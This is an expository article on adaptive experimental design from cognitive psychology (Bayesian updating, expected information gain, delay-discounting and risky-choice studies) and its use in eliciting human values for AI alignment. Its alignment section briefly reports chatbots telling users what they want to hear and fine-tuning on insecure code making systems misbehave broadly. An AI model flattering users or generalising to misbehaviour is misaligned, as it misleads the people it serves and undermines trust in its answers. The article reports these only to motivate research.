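# Adaptive experimental design from cognitive psychology, applied to eliciting human values for AI

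## How adaptive questioning works

In adaptive experimental design, each question in an experiment or survey depends on the answers so far. Cognitive psychologists call the method adaptive design optimization (ADO) and use it to measure characteristics they can't observe directly, such as how much risk a person will accept or how quickly a memory fades. Statisticians call it Bayesian optimal experimental design, and computer scientists consider it a form of active learning, in which a program chooses the data it learns from.

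The method matters for AI because developers who want AI systems to act on human values first have to find out what people value, and they mostly do this by asking. A typical question is a pairwise comparison, in which a person says which of two options they prefer, such as two chatbot replies or two patients who need the same organ. People will answer only so many of these questions. Imai and Camerer (2016), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Budget Set Choices Using Optimal Adaptive Design*, note that participants in online studies quit when an experiment runs too long, which makes it harder to draw conclusions from those who stay, and that highly trained professionals have little time to spare.

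Many of the questions a developer could ask reveal almost nothing. If one chatbot reply is useful and the other is gibberish, almost everyone picks the useful one, so the answer doesn't distinguish people who value honesty from people who value tact. Other comparisons are so evenly matched that people answer almost at random. A developer who can ask twenty questions would like all of them to fall between these extremes, but which questions do so differs from person to person.

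Researchers have usually found good questions by hunch. Imai and Camerer describe how this normally happens in experimental social science: someone has an idea about what to ask, others adjust it by trial and error, and a standard method emerges. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* that hunches work poorly when the theory being tested is a computational model of the mind, because such models often make counter-intuitive predictions. In adaptive design, researchers use a calculation to choose the questions instead.

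### A model of the person who answers

Suppose a city has a grant to spend, and its residents judge spending plans by two things: how fairly a plan spreads the money and how much total benefit it produces. Let $w$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a resident gives to fairness, which leaves $1-w$ for total benefit. A plan $X$ with fairness score $f(X)$ and benefit score $b(X)$ is then worth

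$$u_w(X) = w\,f(X) + (1-w)\,b(X)$$

to that resident. The weight $w$ is a latent parameter: nobody can observe it, and a researcher has to infer it from the resident's choices.

To make that inference the researcher needs a choice model, a formula that gives the probability of each answer to a question for given latent parameters. For pairwise comparisons the usual one is the logistic formula:

$$P(X \text{ over } Y \mid w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[u_w(X)-u_w(Y)]}}$$

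The wider the gap in value between the two plans, the more likely the resident is to pick the one they value more. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the gap affects the choice. At $\beta = 0$, the resident is equally likely to pick either plan, and as $\beta$ grows, they almost never pick the one they value less. This allows for response noise, which is variation in a person's answers that the latent parameters do not explain, such as the effect of a slip of the finger, a lapse of attention, or a mood.

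If plan $X$ is one point fairer than plan $Y$ and one point less beneficial, the gap in value is $w - (1-w) = 2w-1$. With $\beta$ at about 3.7, a resident whose weight is 0.8 picks the fairer plan nine times in ten, one whose weight is 0.2 picks it one time in ten, and one whose weight is 0.5 is equally likely to pick either plan.

*Knowing what to know* (Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell, 2024) describes the general setup. A cognitive model links each stimulus to a probability distribution over responses, and its parameters represent traits that may vary between participants but stay constant within each participant. Constancy within a participant is a large assumption when the traits are values.

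### From prior to posterior

Imai and Camerer list four things the researcher has to supply before the first question: a set of possible questions, a set of hypotheses about the respondent, a probability for each hypothesis, and a numerical measure of how well a question is likely to distinguish between the hypotheses. The procedure then runs as a loop.

1. The researcher starts from a prior, the probabilities given to the possible parameter values before an answer comes in. The prior may be flat, or it may draw on earlier studies of similar people.
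2. A computer scores every candidate question. For each one it works out how likely each answer is, what the probabilities would become after that answer, and how much uncertainty would remain.
3. The respondent answers the question with the highest score.
4. The computer revises the probabilities by Bayes's rule. If the question was $x$ and the answer $y$, then

$$p(\theta \mid y, x) = \frac{p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta, x)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta')\,p(y \mid \theta', x)}$$

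where $\theta$ stands for the latent parameters and $p(y \mid \theta, x)$ comes from the choice model. Values that made the answer likely gain probability and the others lose it. The result is the posterior.

5. The posterior becomes the new prior, and the computer scores the questions again. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, give the two usual rules for stopping: the respondent has answered a set number of questions, or the estimate has become more precise than some threshold fixed in advance.

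The computer keeps the estimate up to date throughout, so it is ready as soon as the respondent finishes.

The loop also tolerates mistakes. Chapman and colleagues contrast it with partitioning methods, which narrow the range of possible values step by step, so one careless answer can permanently exclude the correct value. Under Bayes's rule, an answer makes some values less probable without eliminating them, so later answers can make them more probable again. The procedure can also estimate a person's consistency ($\beta$ in the logistic formula) along with the other latent parameters, so that an erratic respondent's answers count for less.

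The standard way to test whether the scoring step improves accuracy is to compare it with a baseline that runs the same elicitation with questions drawn at random. The choice model and the updating stay the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from how the questions are selected. The comparison is fair only if the baseline draws from a reasonable pool of questions, because a researcher can make any adaptive method look good by filling the pool with useless ones.

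### What a question is worth

The loop depends on step 2, and the usual score there is expected information gain: how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

in units called bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. The expected information gain of a question $x$ is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior, with the average taken over the possible answers. This quantity is the mutual information between the parameters and the answer $Y$:

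$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = I(\theta;Y \mid x) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta \mid y,x)\big] = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(Y \mid \theta,x)\big]$$

The last two expressions are equal because mutual information is symmetric, as Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung note in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*. An answer reduces uncertainty about the person by exactly as much as knowing the person would reduce uncertainty about the answer. The final expression is usually easier to think about. Its first term is how unpredictable the answer is, and its second is how unpredictable the answer would still be, because of response noise, if the researcher already knew the parameters. The researcher can learn about the person only from what remains after subtracting the second term from the first.

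Suppose the researcher knows that a resident's fairness weight is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and considers each value equally likely. The researcher has three candidate questions. For each one, the resident answers yes or no to "do you prefer the first plan?"

| Question | P(yes), w = 0.2 | P(yes), w = 0.5 | P(yes), w = 0.8 | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Part due to noise (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
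|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Question A is the earlier comparison between a fairer plan and a more beneficial one. Averaged over the three weights, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the answer is one bit. If the researcher knew the weight, the uncertainty would be 0.47 bits for a resident at either extreme and one bit for a resident in the middle. The average is 0.65 bits, which is 0.35 bits lower than when the weight is unknown.

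In question B, the first plan is much fairer and slightly more beneficial, so most residents say yes however they weigh fairness against benefit, and the few who say no are mostly making mistakes. The information gain is about 0.03 bits, less than a tenth of the gain from question A.

The two plans in question C tie on both fairness and benefit. The answer is exactly as unpredictable as the answer to A, but the researcher learns nothing from it. A researcher who chose questions only because their answers were hard to guess would rate A and C equally, and could spend an entire interview collecting random answers.

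So the resident gets question A and says yes. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior of one third by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and rescales the results to add up to one. The posterior is 0.07 for a weight of 0.2, 0.33 for 0.5 and 0.60 for 0.8. Uncertainty has dropped from 1.58 bits to 1.23, so most of it remains after a single noisy answer.

A fourth question, D, shows why the questioning has to adapt. Its fairer plan gives up more total benefit, so fewer residents choose it: the probabilities of "yes" are 0.02, 0.18 and 0.72. As a first question, D would gain 0.33 bits, slightly less than A. After the resident has said yes to A, another question just like A would gain 0.22 bits, while D would gain 0.25, because D is better at separating a weight of 0.5 from one of 0.8, which are now the likely weights. If the resident had said no to A, D would gain only 0.16 bits and another question like A would be the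 better choice, so no fixed list of questions could serve both residents equally well.

A researcher who picked the first question at random from A, B and C would gain 0.13 bits on average, a little over a third of what A provides. Random choice would do better if the pool contained more questions like A.

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, call expected information gain the most commonly used criterion and typically the best-performing one. Imai and Camerer instead use a measure from computer science with mathematical guarantees about how efficient the questioning will be.

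The calculation is harder outside simple examples. When the answer is yes or no, a computer can go through both possibilities, as above. When the answer can be any number on a scale, the computer has to simulate many possible answers, then run a second round of simulation for each one to estimate how likely it was overall. Rainforth and colleagues regard this amount of computation as arguably the main reason the method spread so slowly, particularly where a person is waiting at a screen for the next question.

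The usual loop is also greedy. It picks the best question for the next step and ignores how that choice affects what later questions can reveal. Finding the best entire sequence is infeasible for most problems, and Imai and Camerer cite proofs that it is hard even to approximate. In a recent alternative called deep adaptive design, researchers train a neural network in advance on many simulated interviews, rewarding it for the information gained over the whole interview. The trained network then uses the answers so far to choose the next question almost instantly. Rainforth and colleagues report that such networks have chosen better questions than the greedy loop, and have chosen them faster. However, the simulated interviews come from the same choice model, so any flaws in that model also affect the network.

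The score also depends on the prior. Every figure in the table above assumes that the three weights are equally common, and if that is wrong, the researcher will misjudge which question is best. Sloman and colleagues point out that the prior is therefore both the starting point for inference and an influence on which data are collected. In their simulations, a poor prior did relatively little harm when the aim was to estimate a person's parameters, and ADO still beat other ways of choosing questions. When the aim was to decide which of several models describes a person, a poor prior could favor the wrong model, and ADO made the error worse. Learning how much weight someone gives to fairness is parameter estimation, where a poor prior is less harmful, as long as the researcher is right that people weigh fairness against benefit at all.

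### Where the method came from

Chapman and colleagues trace the idea of choosing observations by their worth to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1879 described an economic theory of experimentation and applied it to the study of gravity. In *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, Wible (1994) reads Peirce's note as a model of how scientists should select research projects, one that includes a ratio of marginal utilities. He suggests the note may be the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

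Chapman and colleagues trace the idea of changing course as results come in, which was not part of Peirce's theory, to the statistician Abraham Wald. In his sequential analysis, the data collected so far determine how much more to collect. According to *A Review of Sequential Analysis*, by Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, the field began with ballistics testing for the US military during the Second World War, where each unnecessary test cost money.

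The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the scoring rule in 1956. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Lindley suggested that if an experiment's only purpose is to gain knowledge, it should be judged by how much information the posterior is expected to contain. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) still uses this measure, mutual information, to score candidate experiments and credits it to Lindley.

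Researchers on perception had meanwhile developed adaptive procedures that did not use information theory. In a staircase procedure for hearing, the experimenter makes a tone quieter each time the listener detects it and louder each time the listener misses it, so the volume settles around the listener's threshold, the faintest sound they can hear. Georg von Békésy used a version of this in 1947, and *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, a description of software for hearing tests, calls staircases perhaps the oldest adaptive procedures in the study of perception. Staircases are simple and work well when one parameter varies between people. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* explains that they are much less useful when two parameters vary, because the tones may cluster too narrowly to estimate the second. The review *Adaptive stimulus optimization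 for sensory systems neuroscience* traces the development from staircases to QUEST, a procedure that places each stimulus at the current Bayesian estimate of the threshold, and then to procedures that choose stimuli by expected information gain.

The mathematics of computerized adaptive testing in education is close to that of the interview about the city grant. A student who answers correctly gets a harder question, and a student who answers incorrectly gets an easier one. The student's ability is the latent parameter, and a formula that gives the probability of a correct answer at each level of ability replaces the choice model.

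Cognitive psychology adopted the full method around 2010, when Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues published *Adaptive Design Optimization* (ADO). They wanted to tell rival models of the mind apart. The power, exponential and hyperbolic models of forgetting fit existing data so similarly that decades of experiments had failed to separate them. In the first ADO experiments with human participants, Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung had people memorize lists of six words, kept them busy for a number of seconds chosen by the algorithm, and then asked them to recall the words. Every experiment began with delays of 1, 7 and 12 seconds, where the models' predictions differed most. Based on each participant's results, the algorithm then chose delays for the next stage, such as 1, 11 and 36 seconds for one person and 1, 9 and 35 for another.

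The experiment ran four times, with five participants each time. The power model clearly led in two runs, with probabilities of 0.89 and above 0.99, and the other two runs were inconclusive. An adaptive design can choose the most informative question for each participant, but the answers may still not settle which model is right.

### Why cognitive scientists want a part in alignment

AI alignment means getting AI systems to act in line with human values, including when nobody is watching. Much of this work already relies on psychological measurement. Developers collect human comparisons of AI outputs, train a reward model to predict them, and use that model's scores to train the system. Yet cognitive scientists, who have studied such judgments for decades, have had little influence on how the leading systems are built.

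Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, call this a missed opportunity. Their lead author works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They argue that current training methods produce shallow alignment, and point to chatbots that tell users what they want to hear and to evidence that fine-tuning a system (training it further) on examples of insecure computer code can make it behave badly in many unrelated settings. They then pose four questions for the field:

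- What is the target of alignment, if human values are latent, depend on context, differ between people and change over time?
- How can people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves?
- How does contact with AI change people's values, and what should alignment do about it?
- What do human feedback signals actually measure?

The case for psychology is most concrete for the last of these. Research on judgment has documented many ways people's choices depart from their preferences. Adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, seeing an arbitrary number can pull their estimates toward it, and people often settle for the first acceptable option. Voudouris and colleagues argue that the same effects distort the feedback developers use in training, and that hardly anyone has applied this research to judgments of open-ended text.

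In their paper, they ask which methods from cognitive science alignment researchers underuse, and leave that for the workshop to discuss. They do not propose adaptive design, but it is an obvious candidate because it was made for inferring hidden quantities from a small number of noisy choices. Neil Bramley, who co-organized the workshop, also co-authored the paper by Valentin and colleagues on designing experiments by calculation. Adaptive design does not answer the workshop's fourth question by itself, though. If a distortion pushes every answer in the same direction, a more efficient procedure reaches the wrong number sooner. To correct for the distortion, the researcher would have to know about it and include it in the choice model.

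Describing values as latent suggests that psychologists' existing methods can measure them, but if values vary with context and change over time, there may be no fixed quantity to measure.

### What the method takes for granted

The choice model has to be roughly right. It is misspecified if no parameter values make it match how the person really decides. For example, a resident might care only about how a plan treats the poorest district. No value of $w$ describes that resident, but the procedure will still report one, perhaps with great confidence. A wrong model causes errors in any statistical method, but Rainforth and colleagues explain that the problem can be worse here because the model is used both to interpret the answers and to choose the questions. The posterior also expresses uncertainty only among the values the model allows, not about whether the model itself is wrong. In bad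 cases the procedure keeps asking a narrow range of similar questions and never asks the one that would expose the problem. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, study the resulting error, which arises because adaptively chosen questions are unrepresentative of the situations the model will be used for. Rainforth and colleagues concede that simpler rules of thumb for choosing questions may be better where nobody can build an accurate model.

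Adaptive questioning also requires stable preferences, because Bayes's rule combines the first answer and the twentieth as though both came from the same $w$. If a resident starts out undecided and forms a view along the way, or weighs fairness differently for schools than for roads, the posterior can converge on an average that the resident never held. Psychologists can often assume that eyesight or memory stays stable over half an hour, but researchers have to check whether moral judgments do too.

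The method also requires people to answer truthfully, apart from random slips. Imai and Camerer acknowledge that, because the questions depend on earlier answers, a participant could in theory misreport early on to get more valuable questions later. When the questions concern public decisions or the conduct of an AI system, respondents may also misreport to influence the outcome. A resident whose weight on fairness is 0.6 might answer as though it were 0.9 if they suspect that the city will average everyone's answers. The posterior would then look the same as that of a neighbor whose weight really is 0.9.

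## Psychology experiments on risky choice and delayed rewards

Psychologists have tested adaptive design mostly on memory and on questions about money, such as which of two gambles a person would take, or whether they would prefer a small sum today or a larger one next year. Money questions suit the method well because respondents have little reason to lie about imaginary money, and decades of earlier experiments provide candidate formulas for the choice model. If adaptive questions didn't help here, they would be unlikely to help with moral judgments.

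### Telling theories of risky choice apart

Under expected utility theory, a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding up the results. Under prospect theory, the person distorts the probabilities first, typically giving small ones too much weight and large ones too little. To find out which theory describes people better, an experimenter has to offer gambles on which the two theories predict different choices, and such gambles are surprisingly hard to find.

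Suppose someone is offered either $60 for certain or a 75% chance of $100, and takes the $60. Expected utility theory can explain this choice if $100 is worth less than a third more to them than $60. Prospect theory can also explain it, because under a standard version of its weighting formula, people treat a 75% chance as if it were about 57%. Both theories have adjustable parameters, so almost any single choice fits either of them.

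In a second question, the experimenter can offer the same person a 20% chance of $60 or a 15% chance of $100. Both probabilities are a fifth of those in the first question, so under expected utility theory anyone who took the sure $60 should also take the 20% chance of $60. Under the prospect theory formula, 20% feels like 26% and 15% feels like 23%. The two chances now seem almost the same, which makes the bigger prize more tempting. Unless they made a mistake, someone who chooses the sure $60 in the first question and the 15% chance of $100 in the second contradicts expected utility theory.

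Even this pair of questions cannot distinguish the two theories for some people. Let $s$ be the utility of $60 divided by the utility of $100. Under expected utility theory, a person chooses the safe option in both questions if $s$ is above 0.75 and in neither if it is below. Under prospect theory, they choose it in the first question if $s$ is above 0.57 and in the second if $s$ is above 0.87. A very cautious person with an $s$ of 0.9 therefore chooses the safe option both times under either theory. An experimenter who fixed these questions in advance could not have known that this person's answers would reveal nothing about which theory is true.

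Cavagnaro, Gonzalez and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments*, applied ADO to this problem. They compared expected utility theory, a variant called weighted expected utility, and the original and later (cumulative) versions of prospect theory. The score for a pair of gambles is the information formula from before, with the theory $M$ in place of the parameters:

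$$I(M;Y\mid x) = H(Y\mid x) - \sum_m p(m)\,H(Y\mid m,x)$$

The computer calculates each theory's prediction by averaging over the parameter values the theory still allows, weighted by their probability. A pair of gambles scores well if the averaged predictions each strongly favor one gamble but differ between theories on which one.

For the $60 and $100 gambles, suppose that the two theories start out equally probable, that any $s$ between 0.6 and 1 is equally plausible, and that the respondent never chooses by mistake. The respondent has just taken the sure $60. Under expected utility theory, only values of $s$ above 0.75 remain possible, so the respondent will certainly make the safe choice on the second question. Under prospect theory, the whole range remains possible, and only about a third of it leads to the safe choice. The second question therefore provides 0.42 bits of information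 about which theory is right, while repeating the first would provide none.

Cavagnaro, Gonzalez and colleagues tested the procedure on computer-simulated choices. *Toward a New Application of Real-Time Electrophysiology* describes a similar simulation comparing the power and exponential models of forgetting. At the third stage, the algorithm chose a delay of about 9 seconds, where the exponential model predicted better recall than the power model. Only 39% of the simulated responses were correct. This one result was roughly ten times more likely under the power model than under the exponential model, and it raised the power model's probability from 0.83 to 0.98.

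Simulations like these include the true theory among the candidates. When researchers used the approach with human participants to find which formula best describes how people distort probabilities, different formulas fitted different people, though two of them fitted more people than the rest. Their simulations also showed that gambles chosen to separate two formulas could fail to identify the right one when three more were added. The same would apply to values, so questions that distinguish residents who weigh fairness from those who care only about total benefit may be useless for identifying residents who follow a third rule.

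*Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (2020), which describes a related method, covers an experiment with a larger list of six theories of risky choice. The score also depends on the assumed choice rule, the formula that turns a difference in value into a probability of choosing. Zilker (2022) varied this rule in *Choice Rules Can Affect the Informativeness of Model Comparisons*. In her simulations, seemingly subtle changes in how the rule relates consistency to preference affected how easily one could distinguish expected utility theory from cumulative prospect theory. A researcher who assumes the wrong kind of response noise may therefore overestimate how informative a pair of gambles is.

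### Measuring how steeply one person discounts delay

Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, took one formula as given and used ADO to measure individuals. Delay discounting is the loss of a reward's value as it moves further into the future, and steep discounting often accompanies addiction. They assumed that an amount $A$ after a delay $D$ is worth

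$$V = \frac{A}{1+kD}$$

to a person whose discounting rate is $k$. With $k$ at 0.01 per day, $800 in 100 days is worth $400 now. A logistic formula like the one for the city grant turns the values into choice probabilities.

Each adaptive question offered a choice between $800 later and a smaller sum today, and the algorithm chose the delay and the smaller sum. For comparison, participants also completed a staircase procedure at seven delays, from a week to ten years. At each delay, they first chose between $400 today and $800 later. The immediate offer then fell to $200 if they took the $400, or rose to $600 if they chose to wait. Each later change was half the size of the one before, down to $12.50, to approach the immediate sum that the participant valued as much as the delayed $800. The staircase took 42 choices, six at each delay, and the adaptive sessions were the same length.

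Fifty-eight students came to the laboratory twice, about a month apart, and 35 patients in treatment for a substance use disorder came once. At each visit they completed two sessions of each method. Another 808 people, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, completed two adaptive sessions of 20 choices and no staircase sessions. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between two sessions, with 1 meaning that everyone got the same estimate of $k$ (on a logarithmic scale) both times.

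| Group and method | Choices needed for reliability of 0.9 | Highest reliability | Uncertainty about log *k* (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first visit: adaptive | 7 | 0.961 | 0.122 |
| Students, first visit: staircase | not reached in 42 | 0.903 | 0.413 |
| Students, second visit: adaptive | 6 | 0.982 | 0.098 |
| Students, second visit: staircase | 39 | 0.946 | 0.537 |
| Patients: adaptive | 11 | 0.973 | 0.073 |
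| Patients: staircase | 27 | 0.892 | 0.371 |
| Online workers: adaptive | 11 | 0.965 | 0.339 |

Ten to twenty adaptive choices took less than one to two minutes, including practice. A standard deviation of 0.122 means the estimate of $k$ is precise to within about 13%, compared with about 50% for the staircase. Precision was much worse online, which Ahn and colleagues attributed to the less controlled setting, though the sessions were also half as long.

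They describe ADO as three to eight times more efficient, based on the number of choices needed to reach a reliability of 0.9. That figure depends heavily on the threshold. In two of the three comparisons, the staircase leveled off at almost exactly 0.9, so a shift of a few thousandths could change the result from reaching the threshold after 27 choices to never reaching it. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The staircase peaked at 0.903 in the session where it reportedly missed 0.9, and at 0.892 among the patients, where it reportedly reached 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, the students needed two or three adaptive choices against 24 or 33 on the staircase, a ratio of 11 or 12. With a threshold of 0.95, the ratio can't be calculated because the staircase never got that far. ADO does better at every threshold, but "three to eight times" is not a reliable estimate for other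 settings.

The figure also depends on the comparison with the staircase method. The staircase estimates a separate indifference point at each of seven delays, so it uses questions to measure the shape of the curve, which the adaptive version assumes. Ahn and colleagues mention a much shorter method that estimates the discounting rate in five choices, but they did not test it or include a random-question baseline. In *Active Inference with People*, Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) report a smaller gain on a different task. They ran two adaptive experiments in simulations and with 200 people. In the one that measured ability, participants needed 30–40% fewer test items than with a static design, which makes the adaptive version about one and a half times as efficient.

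High agreement between two sessions on the same day could partly reflect memory, because the algorithm often settled on the same small group of questions and participants could have remembered their answers from a few minutes earlier. Over a month, reliability was about 0.8, which ADO reached within 10 choices and the staircase approached only erratically. Ahn and colleagues cite an older questionnaire with 27 fixed questions whose reliability was between 0.7 and 0.8 after both five and 57 weeks. The studies used different statistics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that over longer periods adaptive design mainly reduces the number of questions needed and improves reliability only a little.

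Several practical details matter to anyone who wants to copy the method:

- The most informative questions are hard ones, because they sit where the person is nearly indifferent. A long run of them can frustrate and tire people, so the researchers mixed in easy questions.
- The prior for the first 15 patients stopped at a $k$ of 0.1, and some of them hit that ceiling. Bayes's rule can't find a value that the prior left out. The researchers raised the limit to 1 for the remaining patients.
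- The main results exclude people whose answers left the estimate unusually uncertain, 71 of the 808 online. Someone collecting values from the public could hardly drop 9% of them for being inconsistent.
- Reliability was much lower for $\beta$, the measure of how consistently a person chooses, and Ahn and colleagues have no satisfying explanation for it.

Short sessions make it possible to measure the same person every day. In *Rapid and reliable computational markers of decision-making for predicting daily smoking behavior* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 79 smokers in a quit-smoking program answered 20 adaptive delay questions a day on their phones, along with questions about risky and ambiguous gambles. Nineteen of them quit. Given a random pair of one eventual quitter and one non-quitter, a statistical model using the first week's task data could identify the quitter 74% of the time.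 The figure was 73% with surveys about mood, stress and craving, and 76% with both.

People with lower discounting rates were more likely to quit smoking, so choices about imaginary money seem to capture something about real behavior. But the evidence is modest. The analysis also used each person's smoking history and clinic attendance, which both helped predict who would quit. Because everyone answered adaptive questions, we can't tell from this study whether a fixed set of the same length would have predicted quitting less well.

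### Why a good question for one purpose can be a poor one for the other

Choosing among theories requires different questions from measuring a person, as an extreme case shows. In this case, a person is either cautious or bold under each of two theories, A and B, and all four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the probability that the person picks the safer of two gambles.

| Question | A, cautious | A, bold | B, cautious | B, bold | Gain about the theory (bits) | Gain about the person (bits) |
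|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0 |

The first question separates cautious people from bold ones very well but doesn't help decide between the theories. The second does the reverse. Real questions usually do some of each, but a researcher who scores them for one purpose can't assume they will work for the other.

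Valentin and colleagues use a political survey as an example. A moderate question is likely to be most informative for placing one person on a left-right scale, because most people are near the middle, but a polarizing question works better for picking out extremists.

*Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort* examines how effort and delay make rewards less attractive. In the first experiment, all participants saw the same choices. To select them, the researchers simulated nine agents under each of three models, ranging from shallow to steep discounters, and kept choices that helped tell the models apart. In the second experiment, they adjusted the choices to each participant.

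The discounting experiments with ADO are better suited to measuring how a person discounts delayed rewards than to testing the discounting formula. By the end of a session, the questions covered only a small range of delays and amounts, close to the person's point of indifference. Testing the formula would require choices spread over many delays, so the staircase data, though noisy, would be more useful for that. An interviewer who uses adaptive questions to measure how a person weighs fairness against benefit would face the same problem, and might reserve part of the interview for questions that test the model.

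### Models that researchers can only simulate

All the calculations so far need a formula for the probability of each answer, which some theories of behavior don't provide. For example, if a theory says that people drift between hidden states of mind, a researcher can simulate their choices but may have no practical way to compute the probability of a particular series of choices. Without that probability, the researcher can't directly apply Bayes's rule or calculate the information score.

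Valentin and colleagues get around this with a neural network. They simulate many participants, then show the network some sets of parameters $v$ alongside the data $y$ that those parameters produced, and others alongside unrelated data. The network gives each pairing a score $T(v,y)$, and training adjusts it to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(v,y\mid d)}\big[T(v,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(v)\,p(y\mid d)}\big[e^{\,T(v,y)-1}\big]$$

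The first term rises when genuine pairings score high, and the second penalizes high scores for false ones. The total never exceeds the expected information gain of the design $d$, and comes close to it when the network is well trained. If the data are highly informative about the parameters, genuine pairings are easy to recognize. The same network then gives the posterior, which is the prior multiplied by $e^{T-1}$. Results vary between trained networks, so the researchers averaged over 50 of them.

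One test of the method used a task in which people choose repeatedly among three options, each with an unknown chance of paying out. The baseline was ten designs with randomly drawn payout chances, modeled on a well-known experiment with 451 people. To tell three theories apart, the method instead produced one block of choices with payout chances of 0, 0 and 0.6, and another with 1, 1 and 0. In the second block, two options always pay, so a person who keeps switching between them shows a preference for variety that unreliable payouts would hide. To estimate the parameters of one of the theories, the method produced three other blocks, in which every option paid either always or never.

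The experiment had 326 online participants. Everyone did two blocks for choosing a theory and then three for estimating parameters. In the computed group, the last three blocks depended on which theory had fitted each participant best so far. The rest of the design was fixed in advance. The computed designs tended to be more efficient than an established design, meaning that the same number of choices left less uncertainty about both the theory and the parameters.

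The data from the two groups also favored different theories. The theory that people tend to repeat or avoid their last choice fitted 45% of participants under the computed designs and 14% under the baseline. A theory with hidden states of exploring and exploiting fitted 18% under the computed designs and 51% under the baseline. Participants had been assigned at random, so the choice of design affected which theory fitted more people. Valentin and colleagues suggest that people may change strategy to suit the payouts they face, which none of the three theories allowed for. In that case, the lower uncertainty is partly misleading, because each design measured behavior that it had helped cause. Valentin and colleagues kept the designs mostly fixed because a wrong model may do more harm in adaptive ones, and because participants may notice the adapting and change their behavior.

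In *Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection*, Aushev, Putkonen and colleagues (2023) adapted every question to choose between models that can be simulated but have no likelihood formula. In simulated tests on memory, signal detection and risky choice, their method chose the right model up to 100 times faster than other methods that don't need a formula, often in under a minute where the others took an hour. The gain is mostly in computing time, which makes it more practical to run the method with a person at the screen but doesn't mean that the person answers a hundredth as many questions.

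More recent work has further reduced the computation required. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) studied a planning game in which players pay to uncover rewards on a branching tree before choosing a path. They looked for trees that reveal how many steps ahead a player plans and how much the player remembers. A neural network trained on exact calculations ranked the trees much as those calculations did, with far less computation. No tree was best by every measure of how well it revealed the player's traits. The players were simulated, so the recommended trees may not work as well with people. *JADAI* (2025) uses simulated data to train two networks together, one that picks the next measurement and one that estimates the parameters.

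*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) changes the purpose of the questions as well as the speed. Its network proposes experiments meant to improve a final decision, and on the paper's tasks it led to better decisions than standard methods that aim only for information. This difference would matter to the city with a grant to spend. If the city is choosing between a plan that is one point fairer and a plan that is one point more beneficial, it needs to know only whether a resident's fairness weight is above or below 0.5. Once the answers put the weight between 0.7 and 0.9, more questions would still provide information about the resident but wouldn't change which plan that resident prefers.

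## Measuring risk, loss and time preferences in the US population

The values of students, patients or online workers may not reflect those of a city's residents. In 2015, Chapman and colleagues used an adaptive method called Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) with 2,000 people chosen to represent the US adult population. It measured their attitudes to risk, loss and delay in twenty short questions. The team reported that about half of Americans accept small bets that lose money on average. Laboratory studies had led economists to expect that most people would refuse such bets, so much of the team's later work tested whether the method had produced the result.

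### Four numbers for each person

DOSE describes a person by four latent parameters. Two of them say how much a gain or loss of $x$ dollars is worth to the person:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\rho} & x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{\rho} & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\rho$ describes a person's attitude to risk. If it is below 1, each extra dollar of gain adds less value than the one before, so the person prefers a safe gain to a gamble with the same average payoff. With $\rho$ at 0.7, a 50% chance of $10 is worth about as much to them as a certain $3.70.

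The parameter $\lambda$ measures a person's attitude to losses. A person with $\lambda = 2$ and $\rho = 1$ needs a chance of winning $20 to accept an equal chance of losing $10. Economists call people loss averse if their $\lambda$ is above 1 and loss tolerant if it is below 1.

The third parameter, $\delta$, measures patience. A payment of $x$ that is $t$ months away is worth $\delta^t x^\rho$, so with $\delta$ at 0.9, a month's wait reduces its value by a tenth. The fourth, $\mu$, measures how consistently the person picks the option they value more. It plays the same role as $\beta$ in the logistic formula for the city grant.

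The formula leaves out the distortion of probabilities that prospect theory allows for. To limit the effect of this omission, every gamble in the survey had two equally likely outcomes. One of the three amounts in each question was zero, which kept the arithmetic easy. A participant might choose between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, or between nothing and an even chance of winning $8 or losing $6.

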